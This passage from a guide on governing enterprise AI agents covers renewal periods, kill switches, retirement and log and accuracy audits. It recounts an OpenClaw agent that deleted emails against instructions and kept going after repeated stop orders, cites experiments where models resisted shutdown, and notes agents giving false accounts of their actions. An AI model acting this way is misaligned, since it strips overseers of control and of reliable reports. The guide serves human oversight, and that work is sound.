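The analyst's notices go to a closed mailbox, and if the agent never had a deputy or sponsor, only the administrator receives a notice. The warning in the report matters most because it reaches the people who would miss the report. The finance team, which copies one of the figures into its forecast, has two Mondays to object.

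The sponsor should normally decide whether to renew an agent, as in Entra. But a sponsor such as the head of support may not know whether the report's figures are right, so the owner should check them before the sponsor renews. For the canteen menu, the owner can both check the report and renew the agent. If nobody is left to decide, an administrator might extend the agent once, for 30 days, while the company looks for a new owner. Repeated extensions would keep the agent running with nobody answerable for it.

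A change of owner or sponsor should also bring the renewal date forward, perhaps to 30 days after the change. If sponsorship passes to the previous sponsor's manager, the manager would then have to decide early whether they want the report. The ordinary renewal still catches departures and job changes that nobody recorded.

*Control 2.26* requires a person to approve each renewal and document a business justification. The form should ask for information the person can give only by checking, such as the name of someone who used the report in the past month and what they used it for. If it only asks "Is this report still needed?", the person can say yes without checking. The owner can also copy one figure from the latest report next to the matching figure from the source system. If he had done this with urgent tickets after the labels changed in May, he would have found 40 in the report and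 92 in the ticket system. He should also remove recipients who have changed jobs, check which account each connection uses, and check whether his deputy can still stop the agent.

### Expiry in current products

Microsoft's tools for this are changing quickly. In March, a customer asked how to notify an owner when an agent had gone unused for 30 days. Microsoft (2026) replied that Agent 365 didn't support this yet, but that its rules could act on conditions such as inactivity or a missing owner. A missing owner is the more useful condition for scheduled reports, because scheduled runs can make an agent look active even when nobody owns it. In May, Microsoft (2026) told another customer that organisations could require sponsors or owners to review their agents periodically, but that these reviews were manual. Microsoft has since documented preview policies that cover periodic reconfirmation,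 notices, grace periods and enforcement.

A renewal date works only if it is enforced. Microsoft writes in its deployment guidance that "a lifecycle policy without enforcement is a document". If the date is only recorded in a spreadsheet, the agent will keep sending its Monday report after the date passes.

Entra's access packages bundle the permissions an agent needs, and Microsoft describes each assignment as time-bound. When the assignment expires, the agent loses that access, but its schedule may keep running. If the package covers the sales database but not the chat channel, the agent can still post a report with half its figures missing. A company that relies on access packages should therefore include the connections that deliver the report, or pause the schedule when the assignment expires.

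Groups in Microsoft's directory can already expire, and the page where employees manage their accounts now shows renewal reminders (Microsoft, 2026). Claude Code's loops, which repeat a prompt within an open session, expire much sooner, after seven days. That limit is reasonable for watching a software deployment, but a weekly report with the same limit would need renewing after every issue.

### Choosing the renewal period

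A shorter renewal period stops agents whose owners have left sooner but takes more staff time. If departures are spread evenly between renewals, owners who leave do so halfway through the period on average. The table compares two periods for a company with 400 agents, each of which reports weekly and takes ten minutes to renew.

| | 180-day renewal | 90-day renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from losing the owner to the renewal date | 90 days | 45 days |
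| Reports sent in that time | About 13 | About 6 |
| Reports sent in a 14-day grace period | 2 | 2 |
| Renewals a year | 800 | 1,600 |
| Staff time a year | 133 hours | 267 hours |

These are averages. If an owner leaves the day after a 180-day renewal, the agent can run for almost 194 days and send 27 or 28 reports.

Shortening the renewal period from 180 to 90 days takes another 133 hours of staff time a year. If 40 of the 400 agents lose their owners in a year, it prevents about 257 reports, at roughly half an hour per report. That is worthwhile for a report that could reveal salaries to the wrong person, but too much for a canteen menu.

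The company can do better by setting the renewal period according to each agent's risk rating. If it renews 40 high-risk agents every 90 days, 160 medium-risk agents every 180 days and 200 low-risk agents once a year, it will process 680 renewals a year. These take about 113 hours, less than renewing every agent every 180 days. The company should also spread the renewal dates over the year. A sponsor whose 30 agents all expire on the same day has five hours of forms to complete, and will be tempted to approve them all without reading them.

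### Testing whether anyone still needs the report

People once asked for a report, so its sponsor may believe they use it. Checking records of opened emails is easy but imperfect. Some mail programs load images automatically, which can make an unread message look opened, while others block the images used for tracking. A person may also open the report just to delete it. Platform statistics are no substitute. OpenAI gives builders each agent's run count and number of unique users, but a weekly report's run count rises even if nobody reads it.

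Asking readers is more informative. Once a quarter, the report could include a link with the question "Which figure did you use, and for what?" If three of the 40 readers answer, the owner might shorten the report to the figures they use and send it only to them. The owner should first contact anyone else whose work might depend on it, because someone who copies a number into a forecast may never click the link.

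A trial pause tests what people do without the report. The agent runs as usual but sends its output only to the owner, who waits to see who asks for it and can then forward them the missing issues. The pause has to be long enough to cover every regular use. If finance updates its forecast monthly, a two-week pause could end without a complaint even though finance needs a figure from the report.

This test is dangerous for an agent that writes only when something is wrong. If an agent reports only failed backups, its readers will take silence to mean that the backups worked. The owner should ask the readers directly instead.

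### Spending caps

A spending cap can limit an agent that suddenly starts running too often. As of 29 April 2026, OpenAI offered spending controls for the whole workspace and credit limits for roles, but no budget cap or alert for individual agents. With only a shared limit, one runaway agent could use up credits that other people's reports need. OpenAI may have added a cap or alert for individual agents since then, and administrators can check their console for one.

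A monthly cap is also a poor way to retire a forgotten agent, because the budget refills each month and a weekly report costs too little to use it up.

A budget that doesn't refill would work more like an expiry date. At $0.42 a run, $10.92 pays for 26 runs, or about six months of Monday reports. If someone accidentally set the agent to run every ten minutes, the same budget would last a little over four hours. A company that runs its own agents could get the same effect by counting runs and stopping the agent after the 26th until someone renews it.

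### Careless renewals and reports stopped by mistake

Renewal achieves little if people approve every request without looking. Suppose they renew half of the orphaned agents each time they come up for renewal, perhaps because a manager who inherited them is afraid of breaking something. An orphaned agent then gets an average of one careless renewal before it lapses. With a 180-day renewal period, it runs for an average of 270 days before the grace period and sends about 39 reports, compared with 13 if no one renews it carelessly.

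Asking for renewal more often could leave orphaned agents running longer. With a 90-day period and the same rate of careless renewal, an orphaned agent runs for 135 days and sends about 19 reports. But if the extra requests made reviewers so impatient that they renewed it three times out of four, it would run for 315 days and send 45. The more frequent reviews would also take twice as much staff time.

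The rate of careless renewal therefore matters at least as much as the length of the renewal period. The surveys give only indirect evidence of this rate. In the survey for Token Security, far more organisations reviewed agents' permissions than were highly confident of fully retiring the agents, but careless reviews may not explain the gap, since a team could review carefully and still forget to close a login. A company can measure its own rate by adding a few dummy agents, whose reports nobody reads, to the renewal list and counting how many get renewed. It should tell reviewers that the list contains dummies, which also gives them a reason to check each agent.

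If the renewal form arrives with "renew" already selected, reviewers may accept it automatically, as some of the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did with the AI's recommendations. Even if reviewers are careless, expiry still stops an agent that has no one left to approve it.

The other objection is that expiry will sometimes stop a report people need. Microsoft acknowledges that blocking or deleting agents that fail a review can affect users who depend on them. But readers can notice a missing report and ask for it back, whereas a report with a wrong urgent-ticket count can mislead them for months. The warnings during the grace period should prevent most mistaken stops, and keeping the agent's settings makes the rest easy to reverse. Someone who can restart agents should be available on the day they expire, because a sponsor in Entra can't turn a disabled agent back on.

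Some reports shouldn't stop automatically. If nobody renews the agent that reports failed backups, the company should send an urgent alert to the head of IT and keep the agent running until she decides.

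## Stopping an agent and retiring it safely

A company sometimes has to stop an agent immediately instead of waiting for its expiry date. Suppose the Monday report goes out at 07:03 with customers' card numbers that the agent copied from support tickets. A reader notices at 07:10, but the agent's current owner is on holiday.

The run has finished, so no switch can stop those 40 emails. The next run is almost a week away, which leaves time to choose the right switch. The company has much less time when an agent is sending payment demands to 1,000 customers, because stopping it after 50 would keep the other 950 from getting one.

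### Seven places to stop an agent

| Stopping point | Who can act | When it takes effect | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The agent's owner | Before the next scheduled run | The current run, and runs that other triggers start |
| Current run | Whoever controls the run or the computer it uses | At once, if the product has a stop control | Next week's run, and messages already sent or queued |
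| The agent itself | Its owner or a platform administrator | Depends on the product | Copies of the agent, and any login nobody revokes |
| Connections | The administrator of each connected system | At the next request, unless an old token still works | The schedule and the other connections |
| Directory identity | An owner, a sponsor or a directory administrator | When the agent next needs a token | Tokens it already holds, and access through other accounts |
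| Gateway | The gateway's administrator | At the next request through it | Traffic that takes another route, and the run's own cost |
| Whole platform | A senior administrator | Depends on the product | Agents on other platforms |

Of the ways to stop an agent, pausing its schedule is the easiest to reverse. In Claude Code, a paused task keeps its configuration until someone turns it back on. If another program can also start the task, the person stopping it should delete the token that program uses to trigger it. Anthropic says the deletion takes effect immediately.

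Stopping a run that has already started is harder. A "Cancelled" status doesn't show whether the report went out, because Anthropic changes a successful run's status to "Cancelled" if someone later archives its session.

Runs can also be waiting in a queue. When a program starts an OpenAI workspace agent, OpenAI queues the run and returns no run ID, so the program can't identify the run later. If a faulty program has requested the Monday report five times, deleting its access token should prevent a sixth request, but the five queued runs may still start. A mail server can queue messages too, so an administrator should check there before assuming that nothing more will go out.

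Administrators can unpublish or delete an OpenAI agent. Deletion is a poor emergency stop because nobody can undo it. OpenAI's security overview doesn't say whether an unpublished agent keeps running on its schedule. The trade-press article *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams* (gdgtme) says administrators can also suspend agents, but the overview doesn't list that option. Administrators should try these controls on a test agent before an emergency.

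Copies of an agent keep running after all of these steps. If a colleague duplicated the Monday report agent to make a regional version, that version is a separate agent with its own schedule. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, which are simpler than workspace agents, can also be copied through shared links that include the instructions and schedule. According to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, turning off sharing prevents people from scheduling new tasks from these links but doesn't automatically remove existing tasks. Turning off event-triggered tasks stops them from processing new events, but they may not pause until they next run.

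The Owner's switch for Claude Code's scheduled tasks is more complete. It stops existing tasks as well as new ones, and Anthropic says nobody can override it from their own computer. However, it also stops every useful task.

With Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for team chat channels, anyone in a channel can edit or disable that channel's routines. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. An administrator tidying a channel's member list could therefore stop a report accidentally.

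### Switches in Microsoft Entra

Disabling an agent's identity in Entra keeps its records but prevents it from getting new tokens. It also blocks people from using the agent, and has the same effect from the employee portal or the admin center, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). A sponsor can disable an agent but not re-enable it, so before disabling one, the head of support should know which owner or administrator to call to have it re-enabled.

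After the sponsor disables an agent's identity, a token the agent already holds may still work, as it may after an employee's account closes. Suppose tokens last an hour and the agent gets one at 07:00. If the sponsor disables the identity at 07:02, the agent could still read sales data until 08:00, long enough to finish a three-minute run. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, points out that a long task may outlive its first token and need a new one. A disabled agent should fail to get one. To stop it sooner, a database administrator has to cut off its access in the database.

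Disabling the identity may not affect the agent's tools. In April 2026 Microsoft listed a known issue in which some Copilot Studio agents used their Entra identities to reach the channels where people had published them, but not to log in to connectors or tools. Disabling such an identity would have left a stored database login working. Microsoft has been moving Copilot Studio agents to Entra identities since August and may have fixed this, so a company should test it with an agent it can do without.

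An administrator can stop many agents at once with Conditional Access, Entra's rules for deciding when to issue a token. A rule that blocks all agent identities doesn't cover agents acting on a user's behalf, because Entra treats the user as the one asking for access (*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*). Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes separate rules for those agents and for agents with user accounts, so a complete block needs all three. Microsoft recommends starting each rule in report-only mode, which shows what the rule would block without blocking it, so someone then has to enforce the rule.

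Even together, the three rules don't cover agents that never request a token from Entra, such as one that uses a key issued by the sales database. Microsoft also warns that when some of its products can't use agent identities, they may fail or fall back to ordinary application accounts without agent-specific tracking. A broad block could therefore leave some automation running but harder to see.

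Many agent identities come from a shared template called a blueprint, and Datadog Security Labs notes that whoever controls a blueprint controls all its agents. A blueprint can serve several tenants, which are separate Entra directories that often belong to different organisations. Using the "Disable in all tenants" command in an emergency can therefore break agents in other organisations. Rencore, which sells software for governing these agents, describes a narrower switch that affects only one tenant. It disables the blueprint's local account there and stops new tokens for its agents. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* treats a blueprint and its agents as separate things to check.

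Disabling a single agent may not be enough if a faulty program keeps making agents from a blueprint, because the program may create a replacement. The blueprint's local account can create new agents, and Microsoft says nobody can revoke that permission, so the administrator has to disable or remove the account itself.

Deleting a blueprint is no quicker. Microsoft warns that Entra can take hours or days to delete the agents made from it. After that, anyone who wants them back has 30 days to restore them individually.

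### Why typing "stop" may not stop an agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let the AI agent OpenClaw work on her email. Alignment is the field of making AI systems do what people intend. According to United Nations University, OpenClaw runs continuously in the background on its user's computer. Yue was giving it orders from her phone.

Yue asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. Yue says the agent lost her original instruction in the process. The agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails.

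Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of Yue's attempts to stop the agent. At 6:00 PM she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to her Mac mini and stopped the agent by killing all its processes.

Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three orders to stop. It is unclear from Yue's account whether the agent read her messages only after finishing a series of commands, or read them and carried on. She also told a commenter that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

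The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the agent had retained the instruction, because her question repeated it. The agent also said it had saved a rule to get approval in future, but that rule was more text for the model to follow, like the instruction that had just failed.

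This is one incident, and the details come from Yue, but it illustrates the difference between telling an agent to stop and shutting it down. A message works only if the model receives it, interprets it and acts on it. Killing the processes worked because the agent couldn't do anything without them. In some laboratory experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown control should also be somewhere the agent can't change it.

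A reader who replies "please stop" to the Monday report may be writing to a mailbox the agent never reads. Even if the agent reads the reply and agrees, the schedule will start a new run next Monday with the same saved instructions. The Grok Bot owner's refusals failed for a similar reason.

Claude Tag seems to be an exception, since people stop a routine by typing a request such as "disable the Friday rollup". The request works if the agent changes the stored schedule. People can ask the agent to list the channel's routines afterwards, but the best proof is that no report arrives on Friday.

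### An emergency stop for the Monday report

An emergency stop must prevent further harm and be reversible. In the card-number case, the administrator on duty first pauses the schedule and checks for other triggers and queued runs. She then disconnects the agent from chat and email.

She should cut off delivery before the data sources. If she disconnected only the sales database, a repeat run could still send out card numbers from the tickets, along with half the usual figures. If she suspects someone planted instructions in a ticket, she should also cut the ticket and database connections, because the agent might send data somewhere other than the usual channel.

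This is easier if the agent shares no keys with other agents. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent, mainly so that a company can tell which agent is running up charges (IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*). With separate keys, revoking the Monday report's mail key also won't stop the agent that sends the canteen menu.

The administrator removes the channel post and asks whoever runs the mail system to withdraw the emails, though withdrawal may not work for addresses outside the company. She leaves the agent's instructions and logs alone because the owner will need them to find out why card numbers appeared. Deleting the agent could destroy them.

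When the owner returns, he finds the cause, fixes it and sends a test report only to himself. The head of support then decides whether to resume the report.

### Retiring the report

Retiring an agent can take months because nobody is in danger in the meantime. Suppose the company has built a dashboard that shows the same 12 figures as the Monday report, and the head of support no longer wants the report.

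| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The owner finds out who and what depends on the report |
| 3–6 | Each report opens with the date of the last issue and a link to the dashboard |
| 7–11 | The schedule stays paused while the owner waits for complaints |
| 12 | Administrators revoke the agent's logins, and the owner archives its records |
| 13 | The owner deletes the agent |

Guy Bourgault, who heads agentic services at the technology company Concentrix, told IT Brew that he would begin by reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity. He would check how people and programs start it, which sources it uses and whether it interacts with other agents. For a weekly report, 60 days covers only eight or nine issues, so the review could miss someone who uses a figure once a quarter. The owner should also ask about quarterly and annual work.

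The activity records won't show what people do with a figure after they copy it. The owner knows from the registry that the finance team uses one of the report's figures in its forecast, so he asks the team to try the dashboard before the last report goes out. He also asks whether any other agent reads the chat channel. Such an agent won't switch to the replacement because of a notice, so someone may need to change its instructions.

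The five-week pause covers at least one month end. The agent keeps its logins during the pause so it can restart quickly, but anyone who gets into the agent can use them too. If the agent could read salaries, it would be better to revoke its logins at the start of the pause and accept a slower restart.

In week 12 the administrators revoke the agent's access in every system it used. Removing a connection from the agent's settings may not be enough, because a copy of the key could still work elsewhere. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight gives the example of an Entra agent that can use Google Cloud because someone configured Google's platform to trust Entra's tokens. A company retiring such an agent has to remove that setting as well.

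Partial retirement is easy to overlook. If someone disables only an Entra agent's user account, the agent loses its mailbox but can still get tokens through its identity. Rencore calls such an agent "half-decommissioned" and checks for it. It also checks for agents that administrators have blocked but still appear as deployed to users.

Bourgault recommends archiving an agent's prompts, reference material and guardrails so that the company can bring the agent back. Pocknell describes cleaning up until it is almost as if the agent had never existed. A company can do both by removing all of the agent's access and keeping the records that explain what it did. For the Monday report, these records would include the instructions, model version, recipients, past issues and reason for retirement. They should not include passwords or keys.

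The owner needs to know what deletion removes. OpenAI can't restore a deleted workspace agent, so the owner should export its configuration first. Anthropic keeps a deleted task's past sessions in the list of the person who created it, and these may contain customer data that the owner's company meant to remove. In Entra, an owner or administrator can restore a deleted identity within 30 days. On the following Monday, the owner checks that no report has arrived and that the old keys no longer work.

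### Who may stop an agent without its owner

The company should decide who may stop an agent before an emergency, because an administrator who is unsure of her authority may wait for the owner to answer. Microsoft expects sponsors to help during security incidents by judging whether an agent's behaviour is normal and authorising its suspension (Microsoft). But a sponsor may be asleep when an overnight run goes wrong.

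| What someone notices | Who may act | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The report exposes private data | The administrator on duty, without asking | Pause the schedule and cut off delivery |
| A figure looks wrong | The owner or deputy, or the administrator if neither answers before the next run | Send the next report only to the owner |
| Nobody seems to use the report | The sponsor | Start retirement |
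| The agent that reports failed backups is faulty | The head of IT | Have a person check the backups, then stop the agent |

Anyone who reads a report should be able to ask for the agent to be stopped, and each report should give a contact address for these requests. The person who stops an agent tells its owner, deputy and sponsor at once. They also tell anyone the registry lists as depending on the report, and the security team if private data got out. Readers need a brief notice before the next report is due.

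The company shouldn't punish someone who reasonably stops an agent, even if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting the agent needs more care than stopping it, since the person who stopped it may not know whether anyone has fixed the cause. The sponsor should approve the restart after the owner has tested the agent.

According to Rencore, Microsoft can also disable an agent identity over suspected abuse or a breach of its service agreement. Rencore warns that the identity may still be able to get tokens until the customer disables it as well, so an administrator shouldn't rely on Microsoft's action alone.

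### Running and timing a stop drill

The consultancy Bain says untested stop and rollback procedures are at best "a hope". It doesn't describe how to test them, but a basic drill needs only a test agent and a clock. The agent should run for an hour and make one harmless query every minute, so that the database log shows when it stops.

The drill leader gives the administrator on duty a faulty report and doesn't tell her which agent sent it. The agent's owner takes no part. Suppose she gets the report at 10:00, finds the agent in the registry at 10:12 and disables its identity at 10:15, but the database log shows the agent's last successful query at 10:48.

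Stopping the agent took 48 minutes. Finding it took 12, reaching the switch took three, and the agent's existing token worked for another 33. A better switch would save three minutes at most. Printing the agent's registry name at the bottom of every report could save most of the search time, and revoking its access in the database could save most of the 33 minutes after the switch was used. Shorter-lived credentials would also help, which is one reason Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends time-limited ones in IT Brew.

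The connected system's log is the best record of when the agent last acted. OpenAI says 99% of events reach its compliance log within 30 minutes, so seeing no new events in that log five minutes after a stop doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. The agent's own statement that it has stopped isn't proof either.

A shutdown drill should end with a restart, because that may be when a company first discovers that nobody available can re-enable the agent. High-risk agents might need a drill twice a year and after any change to their platform or logins. For low-risk agents, one drill on each platform is probably enough.

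A drill also shows whether anyone would notice a problem. Bain argues that a kill switch is useless if people have no signals for when to use it. If nobody reads the Monday report until 09:30, cutting the stop time from 48 minutes to 10 won't help with an error at 07:00. The company would do better to hold each report for a person's approval.

### When other people need the report

Stopping an agent can disrupt work that depends on it, but waiting to be certain there is a problem can cost more. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $300 in staff time, mostly because finance has to look up its figure by hand, and another leak of card numbers would cost $10,000. If stopping the agent would prevent the leak, it is worthwhile when the chance of a leak is above 3% ($300 / $10,000).

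The same calculation can favour keeping the agent that reports failed backups, since stopping it could leave a failed backup unnoticed, which does far more harm than a misleading alert.

A company can make stopping an agent less disruptive by preparing a substitute. Bain suggests that agents fall back to a simpler rule-based mode or to a person. For the Monday report, a fixed query could send finance its one figure while the agent is off. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises dividing agents into small groups that administrators can control separately (IT Brew). If the support team's agents had a problem, the company could then stop them without stopping finance's too.

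Sometimes the company can keep the report and stop only its direct delivery to readers other than the owner. If the urgent-ticket count is wrong but no private data is involved, the agent can send its next report to the owner alone. He corrects the count and forwards the report to the other readers, who get it a few hours late.

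## Auditing what an agent did and whether its reports were right

Suppose the Monday report runs for a year and nobody notices that the support team changed its ticket labels in May. In January the head of support asks whether she can trust last year's reports. An auditor might confirm that the agent ran every Monday, read only the sources it should have and sent its report to the right 40 people, but the count of urgent tickets would still be wrong from May onwards because of the label change.

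She therefore needs two audits. An activity audit shows what started each run, what the agent read, which tools it called, who received the report and who changed the agent's instructions. An accuracy audit shows whether the reports were true. An administrator who knows the logs can do most of the activity audit, but the accuracy audit needs someone who understands support tickets well enough to judge which are urgent.

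### What each run should record

| What to record | Best source |
|---|---|
| What started the run, and when | The agent platform |
| The version of the instructions and the model | The agent platform |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | The agent platform or a gateway |
| What the agent read from memory and wrote to it | The agent platform |
| Who approved an action, if anyone did | The agent platform |
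| Which data the agent read, and through which account | The connected system, such as the sales database |
| The finished report and everyone who received it | The mail and chat systems |
| Changes to instructions, triggers and connections since the last run | The agent platform |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list of what to record, which also includes the permission behind each tool call and the rule that allowed or blocked it.

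An audit shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. NewCore's bot, for example, denied that requests had been made, though a gateway had recorded them. Letting an agent edit its own log is also risky, because an attacker who takes over the agent could erase the evidence. According to Surapani and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

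Records from two systems are more useful than records from one because the auditor can compare them. If the agent platform shows one email at 07:03 but the mail server shows two, a second copy of the agent may be running.

### Whose name appears in the log

On Monday 6 April, ten days after the analyst's last day, the sales database logs a query under her name at 07:01. If her stored login still works, the agent sent it. But a security team that knows she has left could reasonably suspect that she, or someone with her password, had logged in. The log also doesn't show which of February's queries the agent sent and which she typed herself.

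South describes this as a common gap. As a remedy, he describes a credential with separate identifiers for the person who granted the authority and the agent using it, so that the log can include both. This works only if the receiving system records both. An old database that saves only a username will lose the agent's identifier.

Without such a credential, the auditor can compare the times of database queries with the agent platform's records. If the platform recorded a call to the sales database at 07:01, the query at that time was almost certainly the agent's. A query at 14:20 with no matching run probably came from the analyst.

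An agent identity makes this matching unnecessary, but it doesn't show who was responsible for the agent on a particular day, so the registry should record past owners and sponsors, with dates. If three agents share a service account, the log can't show which of them made a request.

Surapani and colleagues use "attribution gap" for requests that have a valid login but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider these more dangerous than requests without a login, because they look legitimate. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. In Baron's survey, 69% said they could trace an agent's actions, but the Strata test was harder, since an organisation with one untraceable system would fail it. Surapani and colleagues infer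 that, if the Strata survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability, but the survey counted organisations, so it can't support a figure for deployments.

### Following a Monday run through OpenAI's logs

If the analyst built her agent on OpenAI's platform as an Enterprise or Edu customer, OpenAI logs when each run starts and whether it finishes or fails. It also logs the agent's messages, requests to connected apps, use of memory and any changes to its triggers. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, publishes a list of the fields it collects from OpenAI, and an auditor could use those fields to reconstruct a run.

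The record of a scheduled run includes the schedule's identifier, so an auditor can tell that no person started the run. A run identifier links this record to later activity in the same run. For each request to a connected app, the log records the action's name and whether it succeeded.

When someone publishes a new version, the log can also include the agent's instructions, model, connections and approval settings. In Elastic's sample record, a user publishes version 7 of a sales agent with four changes. The agent can only read data through its Salesforce connection, and doesn't need approval to do so. The auditor could compare such records to find out whether anyone changed the Monday report's instructions in May, when the urgent-ticket count went wrong.

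Elastic lists no field in the agent log for a report's recipients. The log keeps the names of a trigger's parameters but not their values. A separate application log contains the requests sent to connected apps and any results they returned, which may include email addresses and the data behind a figure. Elastic describes that log as a record of users' activity in conversations, so a customer would need to test whether it also covers scheduled agents. The mail server's records are still better evidence of who received a report, because a request to send an email doesn't prove that it arrived.

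OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*, so an auditor would find records of only the last four or five issues of a weekly report. A company that wants a longer record has to download the logs continuously, and OpenAI (2025) has published sample scripts for this. If the download job fails and nobody notices for six weeks, the company permanently loses the first 12 days of records. The job therefore needs an owner and its own failure alert.

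OpenAI supplies the logs as files that nobody can alter, but the company has to protect the copies it downloads. It should store them where the agent's owner can't edit them. OpenAI may also deliver the same event more than once. The software that imports the files has to use the event identifiers to remove duplicates, or the auditor may count one email twice.

### What other platforms keep

A company that writes its own agent on top of OpenAI's models gets much less audit information from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Admin and audit logs API for the API platform* describes a log of administrative changes, such as new keys and service accounts. The log doesn't include what the agent sent to the model or what the model answered, so the company has to record the agent's runs itself.

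In Microsoft Entra, an administrator can filter the sign-in log to show only agents. The log shows when an agent obtained access, but an auditor has to check the connected system to find out what the agent read. Entra's separate audit log records directory changes but has no special label for new agents. Microsoft says this log lists the creation of an agent identity as "Create service principal", so an auditor who searches for "agent" could miss it.

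Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* describes an export of activity events, chats and files. The export now includes events from Anthropic's audit log, but that log doesn't cover Cowork, so an auditor checking a Cowork task would need the exported sessions. Only the customer's Primary Owner, its most senior administrator, can turn on the export, and a company should have this done before it needs an audit.

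| Source | What it records | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents | Runs, app requests, messages, memory and changes | 30 days |
| OpenAI's platform for developers | Administrative changes only | No short fixed limit |
| Microsoft Entra | Agents' sign-ins and directory changes | Microsoft's guide gives no period |
| Anthropic's Compliance API | Activity, chats, files and audit events | Anthropic's article gives no period |

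If the vendor does not state how long it keeps logs, the administrator should get the retention period in writing, or export the logs and find the oldest entry.

### Tracing a figure to its source

To check a figure's accuracy, an auditor needs its definition, a saved copy of the source data and the calculation. In May, the agent reported 40 urgent tickets, which was the correct number of priority 1 tickets but excluded priority 2. An auditor who compared that figure only with the tickets the agent had selected would pass it. The head of support should therefore approve a written definition, such as "tickets labelled priority 1 or priority 2 that customers opened last week", and the date from which it applies.

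The saved copy matters because sources can change after a report goes out. Suppose the report of 9 March gave weekly sales of $210,000, but the following January the database shows $204,000 for the same week. The agent may have made a mistake, or the database may have deducted later refunds from the original week. A copy of the data saved on 9 March would show which happened.

The web standards body W3C publishes a standard vocabulary for such records, called PROV-DM, which Surapani and colleagues recommend for tracing agents' actions. A company can use it to record that a figure came from a particular query result, and that the result came from a particular tool call. For 12 figures a week, a spreadsheet with the same information would be enough.

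Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a saved copy. The data, the model and the agent's memory may all have changed since, and even if they haven't, the model may choose different tickets. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) lists this lack of reproducibility among the obstacles to auditing AI systems. If the second run gives a different figure, the auditor still doesn't know which one is right, and if the figures match, the agent may have made the same mistake twice. Applying the written definition to the saved data with a fixed query is a better check.

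The auditor should also check the report's text. In "Urgent tickets fell by 58%", the percentage is calculated correctly, but the two counts aren't comparable. The remark that the team seems to be clearing its backlog has no source, so the auditor should mark it as unsupported.

### How many figures to check

A year of Monday reports with 12 figures each contains 624 figures. At five minutes each, tracing them all would take 52 hours, while tracing a random sample of 60 would take five hours.

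If all 60 sampled figures are right, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the year's error rate is below about 5%, because at a 5% error rate the chance of drawing 60 correct figures would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. There could still be around 30 wrong figures in the year.

If two of the 60 sampled figures are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 3.3%, or about 21 wrong figures in the year. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 11.5%, or roughly 3 to 72 wrong figures. A larger sample would narrow the interval. If 8 of 240 figures were wrong, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would be roughly 1.5% to 6.5%. Checking 240 figures would take 20 hours.

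These calculations treat errors in different figures as independent, but in a recurring report they often aren't. If the labels changed just before the report of 18 May, one mistake made the urgent-ticket count wrong in 33 reports by the end of December. A random sample of figures can still estimate how many of last year's 624 were wrong. But the auditor can't assume the same rate for next year, because the mistake might continue every week or disappear after one correction.

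How the auditor draws the sample also matters. Five complete reports also contain 60 figures, but if the sales login failed in one of those weeks, that one failure would cause six errors. The interval would then be too narrow, because the auditor would have checked five weeks rather than 60 independent figures.

Sampling by type of figure is better. The auditor checks each of the 12 figures in five weeks, chosen at random separately for each figure. This is still 60 checks, but the chance of missing the urgent-ticket error falls from about 3% to 0.4%. The auditor might find three of the five urgent-ticket counts wrong and the other 55 figures right. Reporting this as an overall error rate of 5% would be misleading, because one figure was wrong for most of the year and the sample found no problem with the other 11.

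Five checks are too few to show that any single figure is reliable. If all five sales totals are right, the auditor can rule out only error rates above about 45% for that figure. A mistake that began in November would also be easy to miss. The auditor should therefore also check all 12 figures in the latest report, where a mistake that repeats every week will still appear. This takes another hour.

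Once the auditor finds a repeating mistake, she can work out when it began with a few more checks. She looks at a report from the middle of the year, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six checks are enough to find the first wrong report among 52, provided that the mistake persisted once it began.

### Who should audit, and how often

The owner shouldn't be the only person who audits the agent. If he wrongly thinks "urgent" means priority 1, he will check the figures against the same wrong definition the agent used. For the Monday report, the auditor could be a finance analyst who has never worked on the agent, with a support manager available to explain the labels. The auditor should choose the sample, because the owner may pick the weeks he remembers going well. She also needs read-only access to the logs and the saved data, so that she doesn't depend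 on extracts from the owner.

A small company may not have anyone independent enough. Two owners can then audit each other's agents, as long as neither built the other's.

| Risk rating | Activity audit | Accuracy audit |
|---|---|---|
| High | Every quarter | A sample by type every quarter |
| Medium | Once a year | A sample by type once a year |
| Low | At renewal | The latest report at renewal |

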